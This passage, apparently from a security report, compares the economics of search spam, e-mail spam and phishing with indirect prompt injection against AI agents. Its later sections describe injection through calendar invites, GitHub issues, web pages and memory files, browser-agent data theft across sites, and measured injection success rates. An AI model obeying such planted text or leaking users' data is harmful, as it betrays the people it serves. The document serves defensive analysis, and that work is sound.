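Spammers responded by making the comparison require more computation. *Search + Seizure* (Wang, Der and colleagues, 2014) found a newer form of cloaking that often sent crawlers and visitors the same file. The shop appeared only when a browser rendered the page by running its code, which crawlers generally didn't do. A search engine could still catch this by rendering every page, but doing so for the whole web takes far more computation than reading text. Even the researchers rendered no more than three pages per site in each round.

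### Hacked sites and online pharmacies

A spammer who takes over a respected site gets its reputation without building one. *Measuring and Analyzing Search-Redirection Attacks in the Illicit Online Prescription Drug Trade* (Leontiadis, Moore and Christin, 2011) studied hacked sites that sent people searching for drugs to unlicensed pharmacies. Anyone who visited such a site directly saw its normal pages, so the owner was unlikely to notice the hack.

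The researchers ran 218 drug-related searches on Google every day from April to October 2010, with a follow-up that winter, and saved the top 64 results. In the main period, 32% of the addresses they collected sent searchers to pharmacies. Another 30% were blogs and forums with spam posts. Only nine of the 23,042 sites were on a list of legitimate online pharmacies, though the list was probably incomplete.

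Hacked sites competed better than blog and forum spam in popular searches. The two appeared about equally often in the least popular searches. In the most popular searches, hacked sites were about as common as in the least popular ones, but the number of addresses with blog and forum spam was only 105 per search, compared with 355. During the study, the number of blogs and forums with drug spam in the results fell by almost half, while the number of hacked sites rose by half. This looks like displacement, in which attackers move to another channel when one becomes harder to use, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the same people were behind both kinds of spam.

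A small number of reputable sites had a disproportionate effect. University and college (.edu) sites were 6% of the hacked sites but accounted for 35% of the total impact, a measure that gives more weight to higher positions in the results. They also lasted longer than the other hacked sites.

| Type of hacked site | Median time in the results while redirecting |
|---|---|
| All sites | 47 days |
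| Sites ending in .edu | 113 days |
| Highest PageRank (7 or more) | 153 days |
| Lowest PageRank (0) | 17 days |

These times run only until a site drops out of the results, even if it is still hacked, so they partly reflect reputable sites' high rankings. In a statistical model that separated the two factors, high PageRank and a .edu address each predicted a longer time in the results.

Defenders were not trying very hard. *Juice* (Wang, Savage and Voelker, 2013) describes the infiltration of a network of hacked sites used for search spam. Of those sites, 95% were on none of three widely used blacklists. The network was also fairly small and its membership changed slowly, which again suggests little pressure from defenders.

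The trade was worth the effort. Leontiadis and colleagues estimate that between 0.3% and 3% of visits from drug searches ended in a sale, a far higher share than researchers had measured for e-mail spam. The estimate is rough because it relies on outside figures for searches and for visits to payment pages.

Leontiadis and colleagues suggested two countermeasures but didn't test them. One was to clean up the most visible hacked sites first, since the top 1% accounted for 32% of the impact and spammers would need time to get other sites to rank as highly. The other was for search engines to drop hacked results instead of labelling them, because a warning doesn't deter someone who wants to buy drugs without a prescription.

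### Campaigns selling counterfeit goods

Wang and colleagues measured what happened when search engines and brands acted against spammers selling counterfeit luxury goods. These spammers can earn a lot from each sale. A fake of a $2,400 handbag sold for about $250 and cost as little as $20 to make.

From November 2013 to July 2014, the researchers ran 100 Google searches a day for each of 16 brands or product types and saved the top 100 results. They found 2.7 million results that led to 7,484 counterfeit shops through doorway pages on about 27,000 sites, most of them hacked. For the five worst-affected brands, 31% to 42% of the top 100 results were spam at some point.

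The researchers then labelled 491 pages by hand and trained a classifier to identify the operators by their style of code. It matched 87% of labelled pages that it hadn't seen in training to the right campaign. Using the classifier, the researchers traced 58% of the spam results to 52 campaigns.

To estimate sales, they placed 1,408 test orders at 290 shops and stopped before paying. The shops numbered their orders in sequence. If one test order is number 500 and another a week later is number 570, customers started about 70 orders that week. Some of those customers never pay, so the method gives an upper limit on sales, but it shows whether business is rising or falling.

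| Measure | Share it reached | Time before it took effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demotion in search results | Not known | Not known | Orders fell when a campaign's results disappeared |
| "This site may be hacked" label | 2.5% of spam results | 13–32 days on average | No separate measurement of clicks or orders |
| Seizure of a shop's domain | At least 3.9% of shops | 48–68 days on average | Campaigns moved 64% of the seized shops to new domains |

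The best evidence that demotion works comes from a campaign that Wang and colleagues call KEY, which had 1,980 doorway sites. In December 2013, most of its results disappeared from the top 100, and Google labelled half of the rest as hacked. Orders at its shops soon slowed, and the shops later stopped processing purchases. The researchers think pressure from Google contributed, but they couldn't rule out that the campaign's operators had given up for other reasons.

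Pushing spam off the first page was not enough to stop its sales. During most of March 2014, another campaign, MOONKIS, had almost no results in the top ten but hundreds in the top 100, and its orders held steady. Many people looking for a cheap branded product apparently look past the first page.

Google usually labelled only a site's front page, although the spam was often on other pages. Labelling those pages too would have increased the number of labelled results by about half. People could also click through a labelled result without further warning, which they couldn't do when Google had found malware.

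Brands had no control over the rankings, so they went to court to seize the shops' domain names. Two firms acting for them seized almost 40,000 domains in two years. Wang and colleagues saw only 290 of these seizures in their search results, but they clarified in an updated version of their paper that this method doesn't find every seized domain.

Seizures did hurt individual shops. When a seizure closed a shop selling fake Abercrombie clothes in Britain on 9 February 2014, its orders dropped at once. But the campaign pointed its doorway pages to a new domain within 24 hours, and its other shops weren't affected. The 187 shops that moved to new domains took an average of 7 days to do so after one law firm's seizures and 15 days after the other's. Some sellers moved before a seizure, including a fake Chanel shop that had already changed domains when its old one was seized on 11 July.

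A new domain costs a few dollars and takes minutes to register. Seizing one costs 50 to 100 times as much and takes days or weeks, so brands filed their cases in bulk, often months apart. One handbag sale could pay for many new domains. The seizures left the doorway pages alone because most belonged to innocent owners. Those pages held the search rankings that the business depended on. Wang and colleagues recommend acting against a whole campaign at once, since partial measures let it shift its visitors to other shops.

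### What made the countermeasures work

The most effective measures targeted something spammers couldn't easily replace. Positions in Google's results were scarce and Google controlled them, so it could lower the value of millions of comment links with one decision. Brands had no similar control, and although they could seize hundreds of domains at once, sellers could cheaply replace them.

Search engines also kept a record of each site's reputation. A spammer with a new site had to spend time or money to acquire a good reputation, and could lose it if caught. The record was less useful against hacked sites, where the spammer was using and risking someone else's reputation, and it was unfair to honest sites that nobody had linked to yet.

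Search engines can also penalise a whole site, which makes spam riskier because one discovery can wipe out the work put into many pages. This penalty is safest against sites that exist only for spam. Removing a hacked university's site or a busy forum also punishes its owner and the people looking for its real content, which may be why Google chose to label hacked sites even though labels were weaker than removal.

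An AI agent that finds pages through a search engine benefits from these defenses, although planted pages can still influence AI search on subjects that few other pages cover. An agent that reads a calendar invitation or a new GitHub issue doesn't get the same protection, because the text doesn't have to outrank anything to reach the agent.

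## What raised the cost of e-mail spam and phishing

An e-mail doesn't have to outrank anything either. Its sender needs only an address, and one more message costs almost nothing, so a spam campaign can make money even if nearly everyone ignores it. It pays as long as

(share of messages that lead to a sale) × (profit per sale) > (cost of sending one message)

Spam filters reduce the first of these quantities. Researchers found that the second is more vulnerable, because spammers who sell goods need a bank to collect their customers' money.

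### Twenty-eight sales from 350 million messages

In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured how often spam leads to a sale. They diverted part of a campaign that others were running through the Storm botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Some of these machines sent the messages, while others relayed the operators' orders to them. The researchers ran eight relays of their own and changed the links in the orders that passed through, so that the spam led to harmless copies of the advertised websites. The recipients would have received the messages anyway.

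Over 26 days, the machines connected to these relays were instructed to send 347.6 million messages advertising an online pharmacy. Mail servers accepted about 82.7 million of them. The messages led to 10,522 visits to the copied shop and 28 attempted purchases, or one for every 12.4 million messages the machines were instructed to send. The shop returned an error at checkout, so the researchers don't know whether all 28 customers would have paid.

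The 28 orders totaled $2,731.88. The relays handled only about 1.5% of the botnet, so Kanich and colleagues estimate that the whole campaign brought in about $9,500 per active day, or $3.5 million a year if it never paused. These estimates are very rough because they are based on only 28 orders.

Even so, the campaign would have lost money if the pharmacy had hired someone to send the spam. Hired senders charged a little under $80 per million messages, and a spammer typically kept about half of each $100 sale. At those prices, a spammer needed about one sale per 600,000 messages to break even, roughly 20 times the rate Storm achieved. Kanich and colleagues suspect that Storm's operators ran the pharmacy campaign themselves, avoiding the fee. They conclude that the profit may have been small enough for new defences to threaten it.

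Filters were already stopping most of this spam. In the researchers' test accounts, Hotmail let none of the pharmacy messages into the inbox, and Gmail let in about one in 15,000. Spammers adapted to the filters. When mail systems began blocking the addresses of known spam machines, spammers moved to botnets, which gave them a constant supply of new addresses. When filters began examining the text, spammers varied each message and sent more.

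### From the message to the bank

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues followed spam from the message to the delivery of the goods. They collected nearly a billion links from three months of spam and identified the shops selling drugs, fake luxury goods and pirated software. Most of these shops belonged to affiliate programmes, which handle payment and delivery and pay spammers a commission. The researchers then tried to place 120 orders, of which 76 received card authorisation.

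One order shows that a spam sale could involve many suppliers. A botnet sent the e-mail, which linked to a domain registered with a Russian company. A machine in China directed the browser to the shop, which was hosted in Brazil, and the payment page was hosted in Turkey. A bank in Azerbaijan took the money, and the goods arrived from India ten days later.

Defenders could try to break this chain at any point, but the seller could replace some parts much more easily than others.

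| What the seller needed | How concentrated the supply was | What a replacement took |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | One registrar had almost 40% of the advertised domains | Under $1 when bought in bulk |
| Web hosting | One provider hosted just over 10% of the web servers | As little as $5 for a thousand hijacked computers |
| Bank to accept card payments | Three banks served over 95% of the advertised goods | Days or weeks of checks and paperwork |

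The registrar's customers could have moved to one of about 900 others, so it was a weaker target than its share suggests. Few banks, by contrast, were willing to deal with these sellers, and those that did usually held back part of a seller's revenue to cover refunds and fines. The seller could lose that money if the account closed.

A defender could also find the bank cheaply, by placing an order and seeing who took the payment. Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks refuse certain card payments to banks on a list compiled this way. They expected defenders to update the list faster than sellers could open new accounts. Sellers could replace domain names faster than defenders could act against them, as brands that seized counterfeiters' domains later discovered.

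### Closing the sellers' accounts

Brand owners and card companies soon tried a version of this. Krebs on Security (2012) explains that Visa's and MasterCard's contracts with banks prohibit merchants from selling goods that are illegal in the buyer's country. After a complaint, the merchant's bank must either contest it or stop the sales to avoid rising fines.

In *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues followed 40 affiliate programmes for two years with regular test purchases and obtained a record of which accounts had received complaints. All but a handful of these accounts disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. The table shows the result of the next attempted purchase from a programme after one of its accounts had gone out of use.

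| Result of the next purchase | Accounts with no complaint (185) | Accounts with a complaint (48) |
|---|---|---|
| Payment went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Payment went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No later purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints usually forced a programme to change banks, and it could lose weeks of sales and, in many cases, over $1 million in withheld revenue. Complaints were much less likely to end the programme's card sales, and the last row is nearly the same for both groups. Brand owners chose which accounts to complain about, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

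Pirated software was an exception. One large software company complained about every programme that sold its products, and then about each new account those programmes opened. In late November 2011, programmes began telling their spammers that they could not take payment, and about a week later a member of a Russian-language forum wrote that all of them had closed. At least two survived by dropping that company's software, because only a brand's owner could complain about its sale and the owners of the other brands they sold had not done so.

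Drug sellers tried to identify the undercover buyers. Some telephoned new customers or asked for a copy of an identity document, which also put off real customers. One spammer reported that only about 10% of orders were now going through. Other sellers disguised drug sales as groceries or cosmetics in the payment records, at the risk of heavy fines. McCoy and colleagues conclude that closing a few accounts raises sellers' costs, but driving them out of business takes persistent complaints against all of them.

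### Why phishing may pay badly

In phishing, an attacker sends a message that appears to come from a bank, employer or other trusted sender to obtain a password or install harmful software. The phisher steals from the victim directly, so there is no shop whose bank account a card company could close. *A Profitless Endeavor* (Herley and Florêncio, 2008) argues that phishers limit each other's earnings by competing for the same victims.

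They compare the money that phishers can steal to a stock of fish that anyone may catch. At first, more boats bring in a larger catch. Beyond a certain point, more boats catch less in total, because the fish can't breed fast enough to replace those caught. Phishing similarly empties accounts and makes victims more careful. Nobody can keep newcomers out, so they keep arriving until phishing pays no better than other work:

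H(E) / E = a

Here E is the total effort of all phishers, H(E) is what they can steal in a given period if they keep up that effort, and a is the cost of one unit of effort. For most phishers this cost is mainly the wage they could earn elsewhere.

The model predicts that if better tools make phishing cheaper, there will be more phishing but less money stolen in total, because the newcomers deplete the stock further. In the same model, a defense that only raises the cost of each attempt would drive some phishers away, but the rest could steal more in total as the stock recovered. Defenses that reduce what phishers can steal, such as stopping suspicious transfers, shouldn't have this drawback.

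Herley and Florêncio also made their own estimate of annual losses in the United States:

0.0037 × 0.5 × 165 million × $200 ≈ $61 million

Researchers estimated annual losses from phishing by assuming that 0.37% of 165 million internet users typed a password into a phishing page each year, that half of these people had an account compromised, and that each of those victims lost $200. The result was about one-fiftieth of an estimate by the research firm Gartner, though they warned that it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

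The $200 is the median loss in Gartner's survey, which is a doubtful basis for estimating a total when a few victims lose far more than the rest. Using the survey's average of $886 would give a total of about $270 million. Herley and Florêncio distrusted the average because one exaggerated answer can distort it. In a US government survey on identity theft, a single doubtful claim of $485,000 would have raised the national estimate from $15.6 billion to $27.9 billion.

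Herley and Florêncio argue that people keep phishing despite the low pay because stories of easy money attract newcomers faster than disappointed phishers leave. They add that experienced criminals may earn more by selling tools to beginners. In *Re*, a mailing-list post, Moriarty (2009) objected that less than the American minimum wage can be a good income in many developing countries. This fits the model, which predicts that people with poorly paid alternatives will displace everyone else. Low earnings by American standards therefore won't make phishing go away.

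The model describes averages, so a skilled group could still do very well. Storm's operators apparently earned a good income from spam, while people who paid others to send it would have lost money. Herley and Florêncio made a related argument about underground markets in 2009, which Levchenko and colleagues describe as untested. Spam and phishing also harm recipients even when the senders earn little. Herley and Florêncio considered the loss of trust in e-mail and online commerce more serious than the stolen money.

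### Blocking macros by default

For years, attackers e-mailed Office documents containing harmful macros, which are small programs, and persuaded people to switch them on. In February 2022, Microsoft announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet by default. It introduced the change that year but briefly reversed it in July, as Wixey mentions in *Are threat actors turning to archives and disk images as macro usage*. According to Ireland's cyber security agency (NCSC Ireland, 2022), users could still enable the macros, but they had to follow instructions behind a "Learn More" button.

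Attackers' use of macros fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022, according to Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World*. Computer Weekly reports that the main type of macro appeared in just under 70 campaigns in October and just over 21 in June.

Over the same period, the number of campaigns that used archives, disk images or Windows shortcut files rose by nearly 175%. Campaigns that used shortcut files rose by 1,675%, and at least ten of the groups that Proofpoint tracks began using these files after February 2022. This is displacement, since the same groups kept sending harmful attachments but changed the file type.

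These figures don't measure how much safer users became, because Proofpoint, which sells e-mail security, counted campaigns rather than infected computers. The two percentages also have different starting points, so we can't tell from them whether the new attachments fully replaced the old ones. The timing of the change is unclear too, since Microsoft had announced a similar block for an older kind of Excel macro in October 2021, and attackers may have begun to abandon macros before either block reached most users. One large group can also shift the numbers, as the distributors of the Emotet malware did when they sent a burst of macro documents in March 2022.

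The change probably still helped. Attackers had to develop and test new methods. Many offices that exchange spreadsheets every day rarely receive disk images by e-mail, so they can block disk images with little disruption.

### Checking who sent a message

Senders could originally put any address in the "From" line of an e-mail, so a phisher could pose as a victim's bank. Three checks now make this harder.

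| Check | What the receiving system verifies |
|---|---|
| SPF | That the sending server is one that the domain in the return address has approved |
| DKIM | That a domain signed the message, and that nobody has altered the signed parts since |
| DMARC | That the domain in the visible "From" line matches one that passed SPF or DKIM |

A domain's owner can also use DMARC to ask other mail systems to reject messages that fail the checks or treat them as spam. For a long time, mail providers couldn't refuse all unauthenticated mail because many honest senders had never set up the checks. In 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to use all three, offer an easy way to unsubscribe, and keep their rate of spam complaints low. Honest companies that ignored the rules risked losing access to their customers' inboxes.

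SPF, DKIM and DMARC verify a domain but not the honesty of whoever controls it. A phisher can register a domain that resembles a bank's, set up all three correctly, and pass. Someone who has broken into a real customer's account can also pass, and the sender of the EchoLeak e-mail could too.

A fall in unauthenticated mail is a poor measure of how much fraud such rules prevent, because part of any fall comes from honest senders correcting their settings, and dishonest senders can correct theirs too. The rule on complaints may matter more to dishonest senders. Once a provider knows which domain sent a message, it can hold complaints against that domain, so a spammer has to keep replacing domains or keep recipients from complaining.

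### Training people to recognise phishing

Many organisations also try to teach employees to recognise phishing. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested such training with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare provider. Over eight months in 2023, the organisation sent them simulated phishing e-mails with ten different stories. It had randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link saw a training page, either general or about that e-mail, and either static or interactive. In the control group, the link led to an ordinary error page.

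Training reduced the average failure rate by only 2%, and the content of the e-mail mattered far more. HR Dive reports that 1.8% of employees clicked on a request to update their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy. A company that sends an easy test after a hard one could mistake the lower click rate for progress, unless it compares the results with those of an untrained group.

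Ho and colleagues give two reasons for the weak effect. Only people who clicked received training, about 10% of employees in a typical round, and most of them ignored it. More than half of the visits to the training pages lasted less than ten seconds, and people completed the training less than 24% of the time. Employees who completed interactive training were 19% less likely to click on a later e-mail, but they may have been more careful to begin with. The organisation's separate annual security course showed no benefit, as employees who had taken it recently clicked about as often as others.

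The study covers one employer and measures clicks on harmless links, so it can't show how training affects actual thefts or how readily employees report suspicious messages. Its results are consistent with an earlier experiment by Lain and colleagues, who found no benefit and some signs of harm from similar training among 14,000 employees of another organisation.

The 2% isn't directly comparable with the 66% fall in the use of macros, because it measures what recipients did rather than what attackers sent. Training could in principle protect against more than Microsoft's default block, which covered only macros, since a careful employee might notice any kind of trick. But over 56% of employees in the experiment clicked at least once during the eight months.

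According to HR Dive, the researchers recommend that organisations focus instead on technical protection, such as two-factor authentication and password managers that work only on the correct domain. Such a password manager compares the site's address with the stored one, so it won't fill in the password on a copy of the login page, however convincing the e-mail was. Like Brown University's stricter calendar default, it can protect people who didn't notice anything wrong.

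## Which design choices change an attacker's costs

Password managers reduce what a phisher gains by fooling someone. Other measures make a message harder to send or less likely to arrive. Designers of AI agents and of the platforms that agents read have similar choices, but the best one depends on the channel.

### The channels compared

In the last column, "demonstrated" means that researchers caused the harm in a test, and "recorded" means that it happened outside one.

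| Channel | Who can write | Cost of placing | Can the attacker choose the victim? | What triggers reading | How long it lasts | Who can remove it | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | Anyone | Very little, but far more to rank on a popular subject | No | A search or visit | Often over a year | Site owner, host | False answers recorded, payments demonstrated |
| Advertisement | Advertisers with an account | The price of the space | Only roughly, by audience | A visit to a page that shows it | While the advertiser pays | Advertising platform, site | Unwanted clicks demonstrated |
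| Customer review | Account holders, on some sites only buyers | Nothing, or a purchase | No, only the product | A visit to the product's page | Until removed | Reviewer, site | Demonstrated |
| E-mail | Anyone with the address | Almost nothing | Yes | A matching question, or a request to go through the mail | Until deleted | Recipient, mail provider | Demonstrated |
| Shared document | Anyone who can share or edit a file | Almost nothing | Yes | An upload, or a search of the user's files | Until deleted | Its owner, storage service | Demonstrated |
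| Calendar invitation | Anyone with the address, under the loosest setting | Almost nothing | Yes | A question about that day | Until deleted, but matters mostly around its date | Recipient | Demonstrated |
| Public issue | Anyone with a free account | Almost nothing | Yes, the project | Often the opening of the issue itself | Until deleted | Maintainers, hosting site | Recorded |
| Public repository | Anyone with a free account | Almost nothing | Rarely | A developer or agent opens or installs it | Until removed | Its owner, hosting site | Recorded |

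The best-documented real attack, on Cline, came through a public GitHub issue. It may be better documented than e-mail attacks partly because anyone can search the public archives of GitHub activity, while mailboxes are private.

Repositories can contain harmful software as well as text. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, July 2026) reported that the security company ESET had found a big rise in suspicious and malicious toolsets.

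If an agent saves an attacker's content, deleting the original e-mail or event does not remove the saved copy. Research listed by the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab found that attackers could use text planted in an agent's memory files to attack later sessions as well as the current one, though the effect varied between systems and models.

### The attacker's return

A simple account of what an attacker earns from one piece of content is:

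return = (readings by agents × share that succeed × gain per success) − cost of placing

A defender can use the formula to see what a measure achieves. In the summary test by Khodayari and colleagues, models followed injected text in 3.9% of runs on stripped text and 1.1% on markup or snapshots. The average number of readings per success is one divided by that share:

1 / 0.039 ≈ 26 readings

1 / 0.011 ≈ 91 readings

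If the gain and the cost of placing the content stay the same, the attacker needs about three and a half times as many readings to break even.

These numbers are only illustrative. Khodayari and colleagues warn that their summary test doesn't measure how often an attacker could take over a real agent. Most of the successful attacks were on small models, so an attack on an agent built on a stronger model might need far more than 26 readings.

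The formula also overstates the attacker's chance of success because it treats each reading as an independent chance. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a test by the security company Gray Swan in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63% with 100. If the attempts were independent, the last two figures would be about 38% and over 99%. Some of the test cases were probably much harder to attack than others, so repetition helped less. Repetition may help even less with a single unchanging web page, because a model that ignores its text once will probably ignore it most other times too.

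### Entry, selection and conversion

Entry rules raise the cost of placing content. Expedia's booking requirement did this for hotel reviews, and Google Calendar's known-senders setting does it for invitations. The attacker's cost per success depends on how many times agents read each placement. Suppose a rule makes each placement cost $1, and 1.1% of readings succeed. If an agent reads each calendar invitation once, a success costs about $91. If agents read a web page 10,000 times, $1 pays for about 110 successes, or less than a cent each. Entry rules are therefore most useful in channels where each placement reaches one person.

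How quickly a platform closes an attacker's account also affects the attacker's cost per post. A $5 account adds 5 cents to the cost of each post if it survives for 100 posts, but $5 if the platform closes it after one.

For web pages, selection is usually the better place to intervene, because AI systems read lower-ranked pages less often. An AI system could also require several independent sources with established reputations to agree before it repeats a claim. Agreement alone is not enough, since the pages that Chen and colleagues planted also agreed with each other. New websites cost an attacker a few dollars each, but established ones could cost far more.

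The difference between 3.9% and 1.1% suggests that the way a page is converted affects how often an attack succeeds when an agent reads it. Instead of keeping a page's structure, a developer could discard the parts that visitors never see, but some of those parts are useful. About a quarter of the injected texts in page bodies were in structured data, the machine-readable information that sites supply for search engines. A shopping agent may use this data to find a product's price.

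Checking for hidden text doesn't help against Germain's hot-dog article, which was visible to everyone, but information about authorship might. If the system recorded that a list of the best hair clinics came from one of the clinics, the agent could tell the user or give the list less weight. Labels alone don't guarantee that a model will do this, as Ye and colleagues showed with role labels, so it is safer for the surrounding software to use the record too, to restrict what the text can influence.

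### The University of Washington's browser tests

Some attacks will succeed, but designers can limit what the attacker gains. Browser agents can easily combine the three things that made EchoLeak possible: private data, hostile text and a way to send data out. Anthropic notes that any page, embedded document or advertisement might contain hostile instructions, and that a browser agent can open addresses, fill in forms and download files.

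Ordinary browsers use the same-origin policy to limit the damage a hostile page can do. The policy prevents one origin (roughly, one website) from reading or changing what another displays. This applies even when a page shows another site's content in a frame, as pages often do with advertisements. A person can still copy information from one site to another, and an agent using the browser on that person's behalf may be able to do so too.

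Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven browser agents in January and February 2026. They built pages about the animals a fictional Alice liked, spread the pages across different sites, frames and tabs, and asked the agents about her. They also asked the agents to type into a page.

| Browser agent | Read a frame from another site | Read a tab from another site | Typed when the user asked |
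|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | With permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |

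An agent that can read one site and type into another can carry data between them. Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet could all do both, but the researchers completed a data theft only with Atlas. In one version, a hostile page obtained the contents of a frame from another site, and in the other, a hostile frame, which could be an advertisement, obtained the contents of the page around it.

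The researchers found no working injection for the other three. In a simple test, the user told each agent to do what the page said, and only Atlas did. The researchers weren't trying to write sophisticated attacks, so the test is weak evidence of how the others would respond to one. OpenAI declined their report because it didn't include an end-to-end injection, which is a fair objection to any claim about how often such thefts would succeed. The study is better evidence of what an attacker could reach after a successful injection, which for these four agents included other sites' content.

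The agents also differed in ways the table doesn't show. Claude for Chrome could run its own code on any page, which the researchers consider the most dangerous ability they found. Both Claude for Chrome and Atlas in Agent Mode could read passwords that the browser displayed as dots. Firefox's agent received only the text of the main page, and only when the user clicked a button to summarise it.

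On the study's website, Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe Brave, Edge and Firefox as more limited but more secure. Microsoft, which makes Edge, partly funded their work through gifts, but the recorded differences in access support this ranking.

False information can also pass between sites without any injected instruction. When the researchers asked Comet about Alice's animals near the end of the tests, it listed seven, gathered from earlier pages and conversations. They suggest, though they did not test it, that a false phone number for a bank, read on a phishing page, might reappear in a later answer after the agent has lost track of its source.

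### Keeping sites apart

The security company Trail of Bits demonstrated data theft through browser agents in January 2026. Its *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends extending the same-origin policy to the agents. In June, *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presented a mechanism for this called SOPGuard. PulseAugur's *AI Agentic Browsers Violate Security Policy, New Guard Proposed* reports that SOPGuard enforced the policy in the open-source browser BrowserOS with minimal effect on performance.

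The main drawback of such a rule may be the tasks it prevents, rather than the loss of speed. The Lisbon traveller's agent has to combine information from the calendar, the flight booking and several hotel sites, which a strict rule would prevent. Google uses a looser limit in Chrome, called Agent Origin Sets, which restricts the agent to sites related to its task. The traveller's agent could then open hotel sites but not an unrelated bank account. Roesner and Kohlbrenner say it is unclear how Chrome decides which sites are related, or whether a hostile page could influence the decision. Anthropic takes a simpler approach in Claude for Chrome, blocking some sensitive sites, such as banks, entirely.

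None of these limits distinguishes between people who write on the same site. A hotel's guest reviews and its booking button share an origin, so a review containing injected instructions could still cause a bad booking. Preventing that requires recording who wrote each part of the page or asking the user to confirm the booking.

Another way to reduce what an attacker gains is to check where data is going, as OpenAI did with image addresses in ChatGPT. Zenity's researchers eventually got past that check. A rule that keeps private data away from the agent would have stopped them, but people connect Google Drive so that ChatGPT can read it.

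Roesner and Kohlbrenner doubt that warnings and permission requests can make up for poor separation in browsers, because earlier research shows that people miss warnings and stop reading frequent requests. They propose reserving certain sensitive actions for the user, through a part of the browser that the agent can't operate. Until browsers have better separation, they recommend that people avoid browser agents altogether.

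### How often the newest models resist

Better training reduces the share of readings that succeed, whatever the channel. The most detailed recent results are for Anthropic's Claude models.

| Model and date | Channel tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Coding, in a restricted environment | No successes in 200 attempts |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Controlling a computer through its screen | 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200, or 57.1% after 200 with safeguards |
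| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Coding, against attacks that adapt to the model | 0.41% |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | Browser, in Anthropic's own software | No successes in 129 scenarios |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | Gray Swan's general injection test | 2.0% after 15 attempts |

The February figures come from VentureBeat, the June figure from Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), and the July figures from The Decoder. All of them originally come from system cards, Anthropic's reports on its tests of new models.

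A single injection rate for a model means little, as the two results for Opus 4.6 show. Every attack failed in one channel, but a persistent attacker usually succeeded in another. A company that uses a model for coding can't assume the model is equally safe when it controls a screen.

Models' resistance to injection has improved quickly in 2026. On the coding test, the attack success rate fell from 2.09% for Opus 4.8 to 0.41%, which raised the number of attacks per success from about 48 to about 244. On Gray Swan's test, the success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.6% for Mythos 5, then to 2.0% for Opus 5. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on an external injection test.

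The browser result is very good, but it doesn't prove that Opus 5 is immune. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of attacks, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Anthropic also ran the test in its own software, and another company's product may have weaker safeguards. The tests use injected instructions, so they don't show how well these models handle false information.

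### Tools for sale to criminals

In July 2026, Proofpoint reported that criminals on closed forums were advertising tools for indirect prompt injection. Its *Notes from Underground* lists generators for e-mails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. The sellers also plan to use advertisements.

These tools reduce the skill and time an attacker needs to place content, but they don't necessarily make attacks profitable. A subscriber who earned $3 per success, the price on the scam page that Zscaler found, would need 50 successes a month to cover the subscription, but someone who could steal valuable company files might need only one.

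Although the advertisements are good evidence that sellers expect customers, they are weak evidence that the tools work. Selling the tools may pay better than using them, as Herley and Florêncio suspected of phishing. Proofpoint calls the methods experimental and doubts that agents would process one of its sample PDFs as the attacker intended. Its example of an attack already in use is the page Unit 42 (2026) reported, which was aimed at an advertisement checker.

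Proofpoint thinks most criminals still have little reason to switch to prompt injection, because attacks on people remain highly effective. Tarre (2026), in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, quotes its researcher Yaniv Miron as saying that most reporting on injection still came from research and speculation. This caution works against Proofpoint's commercial interest in publicising new threats.

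### How far the comparison with spam and phishing holds

Like spam, attacks on agents can be worthwhile even if very few succeed. Spammers who paid for delivery needed about one sale per 600,000 messages to break even. A model that follows one attack in 244 responds far more often than that, although the two rates aren't strictly comparable because the spam figure counts every message sent, while the test figure counts only attacks the model read.

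When Microsoft blocked macros, attackers moved to other kinds of file, and they would probably switch channels in the same way against an agent that reads a calendar, a mailbox and the web. If invitations become harder to exploit than e-mail, restricting them further achieves little until e-mail becomes harder to exploit as well. Herley and Florêncio's model of phishing gives another reason to prefer measures that reduce what attackers gain, because when higher costs drive some attackers away, those who remain can steal more.

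Millions of people may use the same model, so an attacker who finds text that works on it can try the text on all of them. But the developer can also protect everyone at once, as Microsoft did when it fixed EchoLeak. A phisher has to persuade each person separately, and training against phishing has to work on each employee.

The person whose data is at risk may also never see the hostile text. Mail providers judge senders partly by how many recipients complain, but nobody complains about an e-mail that only an assistant has read, so the companies that run the agents would have to detect such messages themselves. David Kohlbrenner, who co-wrote the browser study, said in the University of Washington's account that "it's the same attacks you would do against a human, but tailored for machines". He added that agents still fall for attacks that people would not.

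A phishing e-mail is mainly a lure, while text read by an agent can also be an instruction to start a different task, such as sending out private documents. An attacker who steals documents this way doesn't need to take a payment, so defenders have to block the route by which the data leaves. Card companies could cut off the income of spammers selling drugs because the spammers needed a bank, and this approach is still useful against scams that ask an agent to pay by card.

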